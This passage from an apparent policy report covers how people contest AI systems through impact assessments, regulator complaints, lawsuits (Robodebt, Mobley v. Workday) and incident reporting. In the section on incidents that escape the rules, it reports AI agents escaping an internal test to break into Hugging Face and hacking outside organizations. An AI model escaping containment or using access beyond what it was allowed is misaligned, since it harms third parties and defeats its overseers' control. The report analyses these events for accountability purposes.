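The modification dates on the Government of Canada's portal are currently a poor guide to whether departments regularly update their impact assessments. Of ten assessment records on the portal, nine have a modification date later than their release date, but five of those nine modification dates fall between 20 and 22 November 2024. The five records cover systems at four different departments, including tools for hiring staff and processing refugee sponsorships, and two for veterans' benefits. This looks much more like someone tidying the portal than five reassessments in three days. The government also modified the record for ArriveCAN's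 vaccination check that week, two years after it had stopped requiring proof of vaccination at the border. To show that a department updated an assessment, one would have to compare its old and new answers.

Nobody seems to have counted how often departments consult affected people. Employment and Social Development Canada consulted five groups inside the government and none outside. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) adds questions about whether the department consulted the people most affected and those likely to be harmed, so newer assessments should be more informative. A department that answers no must explain why. A researcher could calculate a consultation rate from those answers in a few days.

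The most detailed independent study of a Canadian assessment, *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), looks at a system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk. It compares the government's assessment of the system with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment questionnaire consists largely of yes-or-no questions and fixed scales, while applicants tried to work out the rules from one another's cases. The study also found that long, uncertain waits harmed applicants in ways the assessment didn't adequately capture. People who post about their visas online are not typical applicants, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But it suggests that reopening an assessment has limits, because applicants can't correct an answer about waiting if the form never asked about it.

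### A justification or a commitment

Critics argue that deployers write assessments to justify systems they have already chosen. In the benefits case, the department reported "no trade-offs" between claimants' interests and its own. The problem is older than AI. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on impact assessments in general, cites several studies in which officials completed the assessments after the key decisions. Even when someone tests a system, the deployer may not act on the results. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that a ministry hadn't dealt with gaps in a vendor's test reports for a facial recognition service.

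Defenders reply that even a self-serving assessment is useful once public, because challengers can hold the deployer to it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who uses published assessments to understand the systems that affect clients. A claimant could quote the promise in the benefits assessment that officers will recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about it. A journalist could ask the department to prove the accuracy figure in the same assessment.

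South Wales Police used cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The force had written a data protection impact assessment under Britain's equivalent, for police, of Article 35 of the GDPR. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, sued in 2018. The High Court found the assessment adequate, but the Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020.

The police had assumed in their assessment that the cameras didn't violate the right to privacy. The Court of Appeal found that they did, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to put the cameras. The assessment had therefore failed to deal properly with the risks to people's rights. The court also found that the police had never done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential,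 but the court held that this didn't excuse the police from checking.

The critics are right about this assessment, since the police had assumed the answer to the question they were supposed to examine. But because the police had written down their reasoning, Bridges could show a court which step was wrong. The weakness of the defenders' reply is that Bridges needed lawyers and nearly two years, and the first court accepted the assessment before the Court of Appeal rejected it. The Court of Appeal declared the use unlawful but didn't ban the technology, and the police later had the software tested and went back to using it.

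### A clause for reopening an assessment

A right to request a new assessment would be much cheaper than a lawsuit, but it needs careful wording. The existing assessment must be public, or people can't tell what is wrong with it. The test for when a new one is due must be objective, so that the duty doesn't depend on whether the deployer "considers" the old one out of date. The clause should also cover faults that were there from the beginning, or the deployer could reply that nothing has changed.

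Most requests are easy to check if people have to identify a particular error. If the warehouse states in its assessment that it verifies all absences, Marta can attach her two approved swaps as evidence against this. The requirement also discourages tactical requests, because nobody can easily invent a false statement in a published document. Some people will see a harmful pattern but be unable to trace it to a sentence in the assessment, so a larger group should be able to make a request without identifying an error.

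The clause could go in a law, a works agreement or a purchasing contract. Mushkani favors the last of these for cities, with triggers for re-commissioning a system written into the procurement rules. A version for Marta's warehouse might read:

1. Any affected party, or an organization acting for one, may ask the deployer to reopen its published assessment. The request must identify a statement or omission and give reasonable grounds for thinking it wrong, whether or not the system has changed.
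2. If 20 or more affected parties make a request together, they need only describe the effect they have experienced.
3. Within 30 days, a person who did not write the assessment must check the request against the system's records and send the requesters a reasoned answer.
4. If the assessment is wrong, incomplete or out of date in a way that could affect people, the deployer must reassess that part of the system within 90 days. It must seek the requesters' views before it finishes.
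5. The deployer must publish the new assessment beside the old one, with the date and the reasons for each change. It must also inform any other organization that it knows has relied on the old one.
6. If the deployer refuses the request or misses a deadline, the requesters may take it to a named outside body, which can order a reassessment at the deployer's expense.

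## Complaining to a regulator or going to court

If the warehouse won't look into the swap rule, Marta can complain to the data protection authority, which enforces the GDPR, or to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act. Far more people can complain under the AI Act, but the market surveillance authority is required to do much less for them.

| | AI Act, Article 85 | GDPR, Articles 77 and 78 |
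|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | Any person or organization with grounds to suspect a breach | A person whose own data are at issue, or a non-profit body acting for them |
| What the authority must do | Take the complaint into account and follow its own procedure | Investigate as far as appropriate and report the outcome |
| Deadline | None in the article | Progress or outcome within three months |
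| If the authority does nothing | No remedy in the Act, though national law may offer one | The complainant can sue the authority |

Authorities take complaints into account "for the purpose of conducting market surveillance activities", according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. An older EU regulation on product checks explains that authorities choose what to inspect by weighing the likely hazards, the company's record, and tips from consumers, the press and others. Marta's letter would be one of those tips. It might make an inspection of the warehouse more likely, but the authority wouldn't have to settle her dispute.

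A GDPR complaint suits her better. She can state that the warehouse has recorded two false absences for her and refuses to correct them. If the authority agrees, it can order a correction. If it rejects her complaint, she can ask a court to review the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that national courts must review the substance of such decisions. It rejected an argument by the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse that a complaint was like a petition, so a court could check only whether the authority had answered it.

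The complainant can't choose the remedy, though. In a 2024 case, a German savings bank had disciplined an employee for looking at a customer's data without permission. The Court held that an authority that finds a breach doesn't have to impose a fine or take other measures if the controller has already dealt with the problem. The warehouse could therefore correct Marta's two absences as soon as the authority writes, in the hope that the authority closes the file without asking about the swap rule.

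Marta should therefore include evidence that the fault affects others, and her colleagues should file their own complaints. The authority can't dismiss these just because there are many of them. Austria's authority refused to deal with any more complaints from a person who had filed 77 in about 20 months. In January 2025, the Court ruled that a high number alone doesn't justify a refusal and that the authority must show an abusive intention.

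Authorities imposed fines in only about 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb, which calculated the rate from official figures. This rate is a poor measure of what complainants got, because many only wanted an answer or a correction. No EU-wide figures show how often a complaint changed a system.

### The EU's online complaint tool

Since the summer of 2026, people have been able to complain to the European Commission's AI Office through a web form. The Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* asks for the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the suspected breach, in any official EU language. The complainant gets a reference number. If the system is outside the AI Office's remit, the office tells the complainant and may, with their consent, pass the complaint to a national authority.

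PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains that the remit covers only two groups of systems: those built on a general-purpose model by the same company that developed the model, and those inside very large online platforms and search engines, such as Instagram, LinkedIn and Google Search. Someone who discovers they have been chatting with an undisclosed chatbot on Instagram could use the form. Marta could use it only if her scheduling software came from the company that developed its underlying model. Otherwise she has to find the right national authority.

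Complainants must also give their names, which may put off people who depend on the company they are complaining about. A separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, that tool is for people with a professional connection to the provider of a general-purpose model or of certain AI systems, a connection that customers and rejected job applicants don't have.

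The Commission's page gives no figures on complaints received or their outcomes. Publishing the total, the share outside the AI Office's remit and the number that led to an investigation would take almost no effort. A large share outside the remit would suggest that the form confuses people, while a very small total would suggest that people haven't heard of the form or don't know when an AI system has affected them.

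### New York: two complaints in two years

New York City has tried enforcing an AI law mainly through complaints. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer that uses one must tell candidates about it, have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

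In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years. The department had received two complaints, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors made 12 test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and only three reached the department. The hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

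The hotline can't be the main reason so few people complained, however. Even if three-quarters of all complaints got lost, the two recorded would mean only about eight attempts in two years. For 2024 alone, citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025) lists 206 complaints to the same department under a law on predictable work schedules, and the site's *Paid Safe and Sick Leave complaint statistics for 2024* (2025) lists 436 about sick leave. Rejected applicants rarely notice that an employer has failed to publish a bias audit, whereas workers notice when they don't get sick pay.

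A better complaint form would help only a little. City officials partly credited an improved online system for the rise in scheduling complaints from 159 in 2023 to 206 in 2024. The same 30% increase would raise complaints about hiring tools from an average of one a year to 1.3.

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits on its own initiative and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt trace them to the quality and independence of the bias audits, the data behind them, and the way the companies published them. Even a complaint that reached the department might have failed at the fourth link, because the department's reviewers missed most of what the auditors found.

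All 32 companies had at least published something. *Null Compliance* (2024), an academic study, had checked 391 employers and found published audits at only 18. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, since employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit uses no such tool or is hiding its use.

The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer filing instructions, better tracking of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. But it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and it declined to study why people complained so rarely or to create a process for finding unreported violations. Its limited staff makes the refusal understandable, but the department can't infer much from a lack of evidence when it hardly looks for violations.

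### A complaint that requires a published answer

British law has a procedure better suited to harm that individuals don't notice. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the government designates consumer organizations that may file a "super-complaint" with the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator. The organization must argue that a feature of a market is significantly harming consumers, but it doesn't need to name a victim or prove that any company broke the law. The regulator must publish a response within 90 days, stating whether it will act and why.

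Citizens Advice, a charity that helps people with legal and money problems, filed a super-complaint on 28 September 2018 about companies that charge loyal customers more than new ones. It estimated that customers overpaid by £4.1 billion a year across mobile phones, broadband, savings, mortgages and home insurance. Few customers could have discovered this on their own, because each saw only their own price. The regulator published its response 82 days later and recommended action by the regulators of several of these industries. In January 2022, the financial regulator banned insurers from quoting existing home and motor customers more than they would quote new ones. It had planned to study insurance pricing before the super-complaint, so the ban was not due to the complaint alone.

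The regulator may decide to do nothing, but it has to publish its reasons, which other organizations can then dispute. Article 85 of the AI Act offers much less. The procedure also limits tactical complaints, because only designated organizations can use it and they would lose credibility if they filed weak cases.

The super-complaint procedure's main drawback for AI is its limited coverage. Marta is a worker, not a consumer, so her problem would fall outside the Enterprise Act even if she lived in Britain. The act also doesn't require the UK's data protection regulator to answer super-complaints. A similar procedure, in effect since the end of 2025, lets eligible organizations complain to the communications regulator, Ofcom, about features of online services that risk significant harm. No equivalent exists for hiring tools. If New York had one, a union or civil rights group could have asked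 the city to explain within 90 days why it had received only two complaints.

### Who may sue

A court can give an affected party a binding decision on their own claim, which a regulator may withhold. But the court must first accept that they have standing.

In a US federal court, claimants must show that they have suffered a concrete injury or soon will, that the defendant caused it, and that the court can remedy it. The Supreme Court applied this test strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit agency, had compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked anyone whose name was on it as a possible match. Sergio Ramirez learned of this when a dealer refused to sell him a car.

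Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such a mark in their credit files. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses during the period in question, and the Court let those people claim damages. It held that the other 6,332 had no standing to claim damages over the marks because nobody outside the company had seen those marks. The Court compared them to someone whose enemy writes an insulting letter and leaves it in a drawer. Four of the nine justices dissented.

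The same reasoning could keep many claims about AI scores out of federal court. Suppose Marta worked in Ohio and her reliability score fell from 92 to 71, but her supervisor ignored it and gave her the usual 36 hours. She could prove that the score was wrong and still have no injury to sue over. She might get an order to correct it if she could show that the warehouse was about to use it, but the risk of its being used wouldn't entitle her to damages. State courts have their own rules on standing, and some are less strict.

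The rule that people must show harm before they can sue keeps courts from spending years on errors that never hurt anyone. It also means that people who discover a fault early have to wait until it harms them. By then, a system that scores millions of people may have harmed many others.

European courts are more open to such claims. Under Article 79 of the GDPR, Marta can sue the warehouse if she considers that it has processed her data unlawfully, whether or not she has also complained to the authority. She needs to prove damage only if she wants compensation, and the damage may be minor. Austria's postal service had used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies. One man claimed €1,000 because he was upset to learn which party it had linked him with, although the postal service hadn't passed the guess on. A US federal court would probably have dismissed his claim. The Court of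 Justice held in 2023 that a breach alone doesn't justify compensation, but that national courts can't require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

Organizations can also sue for affected people. Article 80 of the GDPR lets anyone authorize a suitable non-profit body to complain or sue on their behalf. Member states may also let such bodies act without anyone's authorization. In 2022, the Court of Justice allowed a German consumer federation to sue Meta this way without identifying a particular person whose rights Meta had infringed. This matters most for people such as the rejected applicant who has never heard of the screening tool and so would not know to sue.

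The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved consumer organizations sue companies over breaches of certain EU laws, including the GDPR and now the AI Act. An organization can seek an order stopping a practice without having to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. It can also claim compensation for consumers, who in some countries must join the case and in others are included unless they opt out. Marta isn't a consumer here, so her union would have to rely on Article 80 of the GDPR or on national labor law.

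An organization can sometimes challenge a scoring system as a whole. In 2018, a coalition of Dutch civil society groups sued the government over SyRI, a system that combined data from several public bodies to flag people for possible welfare fraud. A court in The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to privacy, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. The groups did not have to show that the system had wrongly flagged any particular claimant.

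### Idaho: K.W. v. Armstrong

In Idaho, the public health insurance program Medicaid pays for support that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. The state gives each person an annual budget. In 2011, it began calculating these budgets with a new formula, and many of them fell. When recipients asked how the state had calculated their budgets, officials said the formula was a trade secret. In January 2012, K.W. and other recipients sued Richard Armstrong, the head of the state's health department, with help from the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho.

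They got past the secrecy by relying on due process, the constitutional rule that the government can't take away a benefit without telling the person why and giving them a fair chance to object. They argued that people can't object to a number without knowing where it came from, so the state couldn't cut budgets with a formula it kept secret. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* describes this change of argument as the step that let the challenge move forward in court. Teachers in Houston used a similar argument against a secret formula for rating their performance and also obtained a favorable settlement.

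Once the claimants had the formula, their experts could test it. The state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records it collected to build the formula, because they contained errors or made no sense. In March 2016, the judge ruled that the formula was too unreliable and that the notices to recipients explained too little. The procedural claim in Idaho exposed faults in the formula itself, whereas the French works councils that had AI tools suspended over a missing procedure won only a delay.

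In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to replace the formula. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* reports that it still hadn't fully done so in 2026, 14 years after the claimants sued. Court orders from early in the case protected recipients in the meantime by stopping the state from cutting their budgets without a proper explanation, but the orders may also have made the delay easier for everyone to tolerate. The study advises claimants to plan for enforcement as a separate stage, with its own monitoring and pressure, because institutions that lose often delay the required changes or make only some of them.

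Due process binds public authorities, so a US worker couldn't use this argument against a private warehouse. It should work well against a welfare office that buys a secret scoring tool.

### Australia: Robodebt

Robodebt was a simple automated system, and probably the most expensive failure of its kind. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency compared the income people had reported to it with their annual tax records. The agency pays benefits every two weeks, based on what the person earned in those two weeks. The software divided annual income evenly across 26 two-week periods. If the average was higher than the income someone had reported, the agency presumed they owed money unless they could prove otherwise.

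Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and honestly reported no income while receiving benefits in the second half. The software would spread the A$26,000 over the whole year and calculate that the student had failed to report A$1,000 for each fortnight on benefits. To disprove this, the student might need payslips from an employer that had closed years before.

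Some people challenged their debts before a tribunal and won. In 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, held in several cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal or change the system. Appeals would have produced public rulings, while Carney's decisions were private and settled only the individual debts. By accepting these decisions, the government avoided a review of the whole system for more than two years.

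The lawsuits began in February 2019, when Madeleine Masterton, a nurse represented by Victoria Legal Aid, took the government to the Federal Court. The agency then recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. In June, Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken. The agency reduced Amato's debt too and returned the money, but this time the case continued. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. Eight days later, it agreed to a court order declaring that there was no valid basis for Amato's debt.

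To settle a class action filed that month, the government agreed in 2020 to refund what people had paid, cancel the remaining debts and pay A$112 million in compensation. When the court approved the settlement in June 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The compensation came to less than A$300 for each person who had paid. A public inquiry then uncovered evidence of what officials had known, and the claimants' lawyers used it to reopen the case. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

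The courts helped end the practice nine months after Masterton sued, which is fast for litigation. But by then the system had been running for about four years, and the main compensation took nearly six more. If Marta sues, the warehouse can restore her bonus, much as Masterton's debt was recalculated, and argue that nothing is left to decide. This is much harder to do when several people sue, or when an organization sues for all of them.

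### California: Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He believes the software's recommendations put people like him at a disadvantage, and he has been pursuing a claim about it since June 2021.

He first complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency for job discrimination. It dismissed his complaint 17 months later, and he sued Workday in February 2023, according to Mealey's report *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). The agency later supported him in court, so the dismissal was evidently not its final position on the legal question.

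Workday replied that it only supplied software and that employers made the decisions. In July 2024, the judge let the main claims go ahead on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent, as Labor and Employment Law Insights explains. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but kept the claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms a protected group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The ruling matters to other applicants because a single provider may be responsible for a fault that affects people at hundreds of employers.

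In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim if Workday's AI features had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard at that stage a "low bar". According to Proskauer, Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. More than 15,000 had joined by November 2026.

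On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up this group and to reject further group claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined, and that none of them has shown an injury traceable to the company. It adds that the applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

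That comparison might mean that the AI features made little difference, or that applicants can't tell whether software has scored them, since a rejection email looks the same either way. Only Workday's and the employers' records can settle the question. But the claimants may be unable to prove what the software did, because the data they have obtained don't include applicants' ages and their expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

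The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. In June 2026, she let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. More than five years after his first complaint, Mobley has established that a provider can be sued over its hiring software, but no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. This doesn't help an applicant who needs a job this year, but it gives providers a good reason to pay attention when they decide how carefully to test their next product.

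### Whose complaints get attention

Critics of complaint-driven oversight argue that it sends regulators to the people who complain most, who aren't necessarily the people who suffer most. New York City's building inspections offer some evidence. An audit by the city's comptroller found that homeowners in Black and Hispanic neighborhoods often faced high fines for building violations, partly because inspectors relied too heavily on anonymous complaints, according to 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints brought too much enforcement to some neighborhoods, but with hiring tools the more likely problem is too little, because the people with the most to complain about may not know that a tool rejected them.

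Even so, complaints help an authority choose which employers to inspect. Suppose 1,000 employers use hiring software, the software has a serious fault at 100 of them, and the authority can inspect 20 a year. People complain about 40 employers, and half of those have the fault. The authority would find ten faults a year, on average, if it inspected only employers that people had complained about, compared with two if it chose at random.

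But if the authority inspects only after complaints, it will never reach the 80 faulty employers that nobody complains about. It could reserve five of its 20 inspections for employers that have drawn no complaints. It would then find about eight faults a year instead of ten, a small loss in return for some chance of catching the rest. The loss would be smaller if the authority could choose those five better than at random. The Comptroller's auditors in New York worked from published bias audits instead of complaints, and found at least 17 potential violations among 32 companies.

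Authorities can therefore make up for gaps in who complains, if they have the staff and want to. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that, since the audit, New York's department has gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division that can handle complex data-based investigations. The division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*. Data analysis is good at finding small losses spread over thousands of people, like the €10 a week at Marta's warehouse. It is not yet clear whether the department will use it to investigate hiring tools.

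Organizations can sue or file super-complaints for people who don't know they are affected, but they have to choose their cases. They tend to need a sympathetic claimant, a donor who cares about the issue or a prospect of recovering their costs. Temporary workers who want their contracts renewed may offer none of these. Organizations also usually have less data than an authority that can demand the company's records.

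A later commissioner could also undo the correction without changing the law, by returning to the department's 2025 policy of not looking for violations that nobody had reported. The city could prevent this by requiring the department to inspect a minimum number of employers each year, even if nobody has complained about them.

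## Reporting an incident

So far, Marta has had to argue that the warehouse broke a rule or denied her a right. An incident report records only that a system caused harm or nearly did. The person who files it doesn't need to know the law or explain the fault, and usually can't expect anything in return.

Incident reports become useful when someone counts them. Suppose 50 warehouses use Marta's scheduling software, and two workers at each one report absences that appeared after a shift swap. A supervisor who saw only two reports could blame a careless clerk, but anyone who saw all 100 would suspect the software. Someone has to collect the reports and have a reason to act on them, though, and under most laws on AI incidents, the reports come mainly from companies.

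### What companies must report

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Can affected people report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Only by complaining under Article 85 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
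| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Yes |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers, providers, deployers and users | For providers and deployers, 72 hours if urgent, otherwise five working days | Users must; the reporting article doesn't mention anyone else |

Article 73 covers "serious incidents", which are malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have complained about.

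The Act required guidance by August 2025, and the European Commission published a draft that September. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions. Recording an approved swap as an absence is a misclassification, so Marta's software has arguably malfunctioned. She could add that data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and that false absences breach the GDPR's duty of accuracy. The provider would reply, perhaps correctly, that the legislators had more serious harms in mind than a lost bonus.

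If the provider does have to report, the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces also requires it to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that might obscure the cause. Otherwise an engineer could delete the swap rule and leave nothing to examine. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall.

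Marta can't file this report herself, but she may be able to force the provider to. The 15-day deadline starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident. If she sends both companies a dated letter describing the false absences, neither can easily claim later that it didn't know. Her letter could therefore lead to a review of the whole system, which an Article 85 complaint doesn't guarantee. But the provider is the first to judge whether the incident is serious, and the duty to report won't apply before December 2027 and may never apply to software this old.

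California and New York regulate the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, so their laws wouldn't cover a scheduling product. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists the incidents that California's law, SB 53, covers: unauthorized tampering, loss of control, deliberate evasion of safeguards, and a catastrophic risk that materializes. A catastrophic risk means at least fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. If a hospital's AI misjudged one patient's symptoms and the patient died, the incident would probably fit none of these categories.

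In California, members of the public can report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, according to the state Office of Emergency Services page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. But under the statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's, so a report from an affected person does not oblige the office to review it.

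New York will run a similar channel from 1 January 2027 through a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that the act gives individuals no right to sue. When the governor signed the first version in December 2025, Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* described the 72-hour reporting deadline as much shorter than California's. The 72 hours start only when the developer determines that an incident occurred, so a developer that took two weeks to decide could report on day 17 and still be on time.

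### Incidents that escape the rules

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the case shows that the United States needs stronger reporting rules.

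OpenAI also told the European Commission's AI Office about the incident. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have their own reporting duty under Article 55 of the AI Act, and must report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

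One reason for doubt is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The wiki was a separate case in which agents misbehaved without demonstrated harm, and TNW finds no obvious deadline for reporting such events. By October, the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

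Small harms that add up can also escape the rules. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticizes the Commission's draft guidance for focusing on single events and calls for it to cover cumulative harm. The article is about groups of interacting agents, but the same problem arises in a warehouse where the software takes €10 from 400 people every week, because no single week looks like an incident.

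### Vietnam: a report that can lead to suspension

Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, covers more incidents and more people. The translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a serious incident as one that causes or risks causing significant harm, so a near miss counts. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly. The authority must verify the incident and may then require the operator to suspend, recall or reassess the system.

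The reassessment power is the most useful of these for affected people because it covers faults that don't justify a shutdown. The law's implementing decree also requires providers to review a system's risk class if a serious incident reveals a higher risk, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). Providers and deployers must preserve the relevant logs and send a follow-up report within 15 days.

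The law defines an "affected person" as anyone whose rights, health, property, reputation or access to services a system affects, even indirectly. But the article on incidents gives a role to users, who include people who "utilize" a system's outputs, and not to affected persons. Marta plans her week around the rota, so she might count as a user. She would then have a duty to report a serious incident, and the authority would have to verify it. A job applicant rejected by a screening tool doesn't use the tool or its outputs, so they would have no such role.

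The authority can decide that suspension isn't necessary, so a verified report guarantees only that someone checked it. At first, reporting may not have guaranteed even a check, because the national portal companies are supposed to use hadn't launched by 5 June 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins found that the government had announced no formal alternative.

### The AI Incident Database

Anyone who wants a public record of an incident can submit it to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and is run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Submitters usually link to a news story or another published account. Editors check whether the event fits the database's definition of an incident, which covers alleged harms and near-harms. If the database already lists the event, they add the new account to the existing entry.

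The database lets journalists and researchers find similar cases, and *The Law of Stop* used it to count how often anyone stopped a harmful system. But an entry doesn't oblige the provider, the deployer or an authority to respond.

The database also depends heavily on what gets published. A chatbot insulting a celebrity will probably be recorded, but Marta's bonus probably won't be unless she gets a journalist to report on it. Faults that nobody notices can't appear. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, points out that this database and a similar one at the OECD both depend on continued support from their organizations. It proposes a US government reporting hub with a basis in law.

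The number of entries can't show how dangerous AI is or which company's AI is worst, though people often use it that way. Suppose one hiring tool has 12 entries and screens 60 million applications a year, while another has three entries and screens one million. The second has 15 times as many entries per application. Nobody outside the companies knows how many applications their tools screen.

Entries also differ enormously in the scale of the harm they record. Robodebt, which produced unlawful claims against about 433,000 Australians, has one entry, and so do many embarrassing answers from chatbots. A rise in entries from one year to the next could mean more harm, more use of AI, more reporters covering it or more volunteers editing the database.

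### How medicine turns reports into recalls

Medicine has the same problem with missing reports and has worked around it for decades. In the United States, patients and doctors can report suspected harm from a drug or medical device to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report the serious cases they learn about.

Most harm still goes unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that, in the median study, 94% of adverse drug reactions never reached the reporting system. People may not connect a symptom with a drug, may not know they can report it, or may assume somebody else has already reported it.

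Regulators can still find signals by comparing drugs. Suppose 10% of the reports about one drug mention muscle damage, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, a ratio of ten. Under a screening rule that Evans and colleagues proposed in 2001, a ratio of at least two, from at least three reports, is worth a closer look if it is unlikely to be due to chance. Someone then reads the individual reports, looks for other causes and checks the suspicion against patients' medical records where possible.

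Reporting incidents can end in a product's withdrawal. In August 2001, Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin after the FDA had received reports of 31 Americans who died of severe muscle breakdown while taking it. Judging whether 31 deaths is a high number requires knowing how widely the drug was used. The FDA's Staffa and colleagues later reported 3.16 deaths per million prescriptions for cerivastatin, compared with no more than 0.19 for any similar drug.

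The comparison works despite the missing reports as long as doctors report about the same share of deaths for each drug. If they reported only 6% of deaths for every drug, all the rates would be too low, but cerivastatin's would still be at least 16 times the others. The comparison fails when one product gets much more attention than the others. Between 2011 and April 2021, Philips filed only 30 reports linked to crumbling foam in its breathing machines for people with sleep apnea. After it disclosed the problem and began a recall, the FDA received more than 116,000 reports by the end of September 2023, an increase too large to be explained by the foam crumbling faster.

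ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found in 2023 that Philips had held back more than 3,700 complaints from regulators over 11 years. Article 73 of the AI Act also relies on providers to report incidents, and an authority that never hears from affected people has no independent count to check those reports against.

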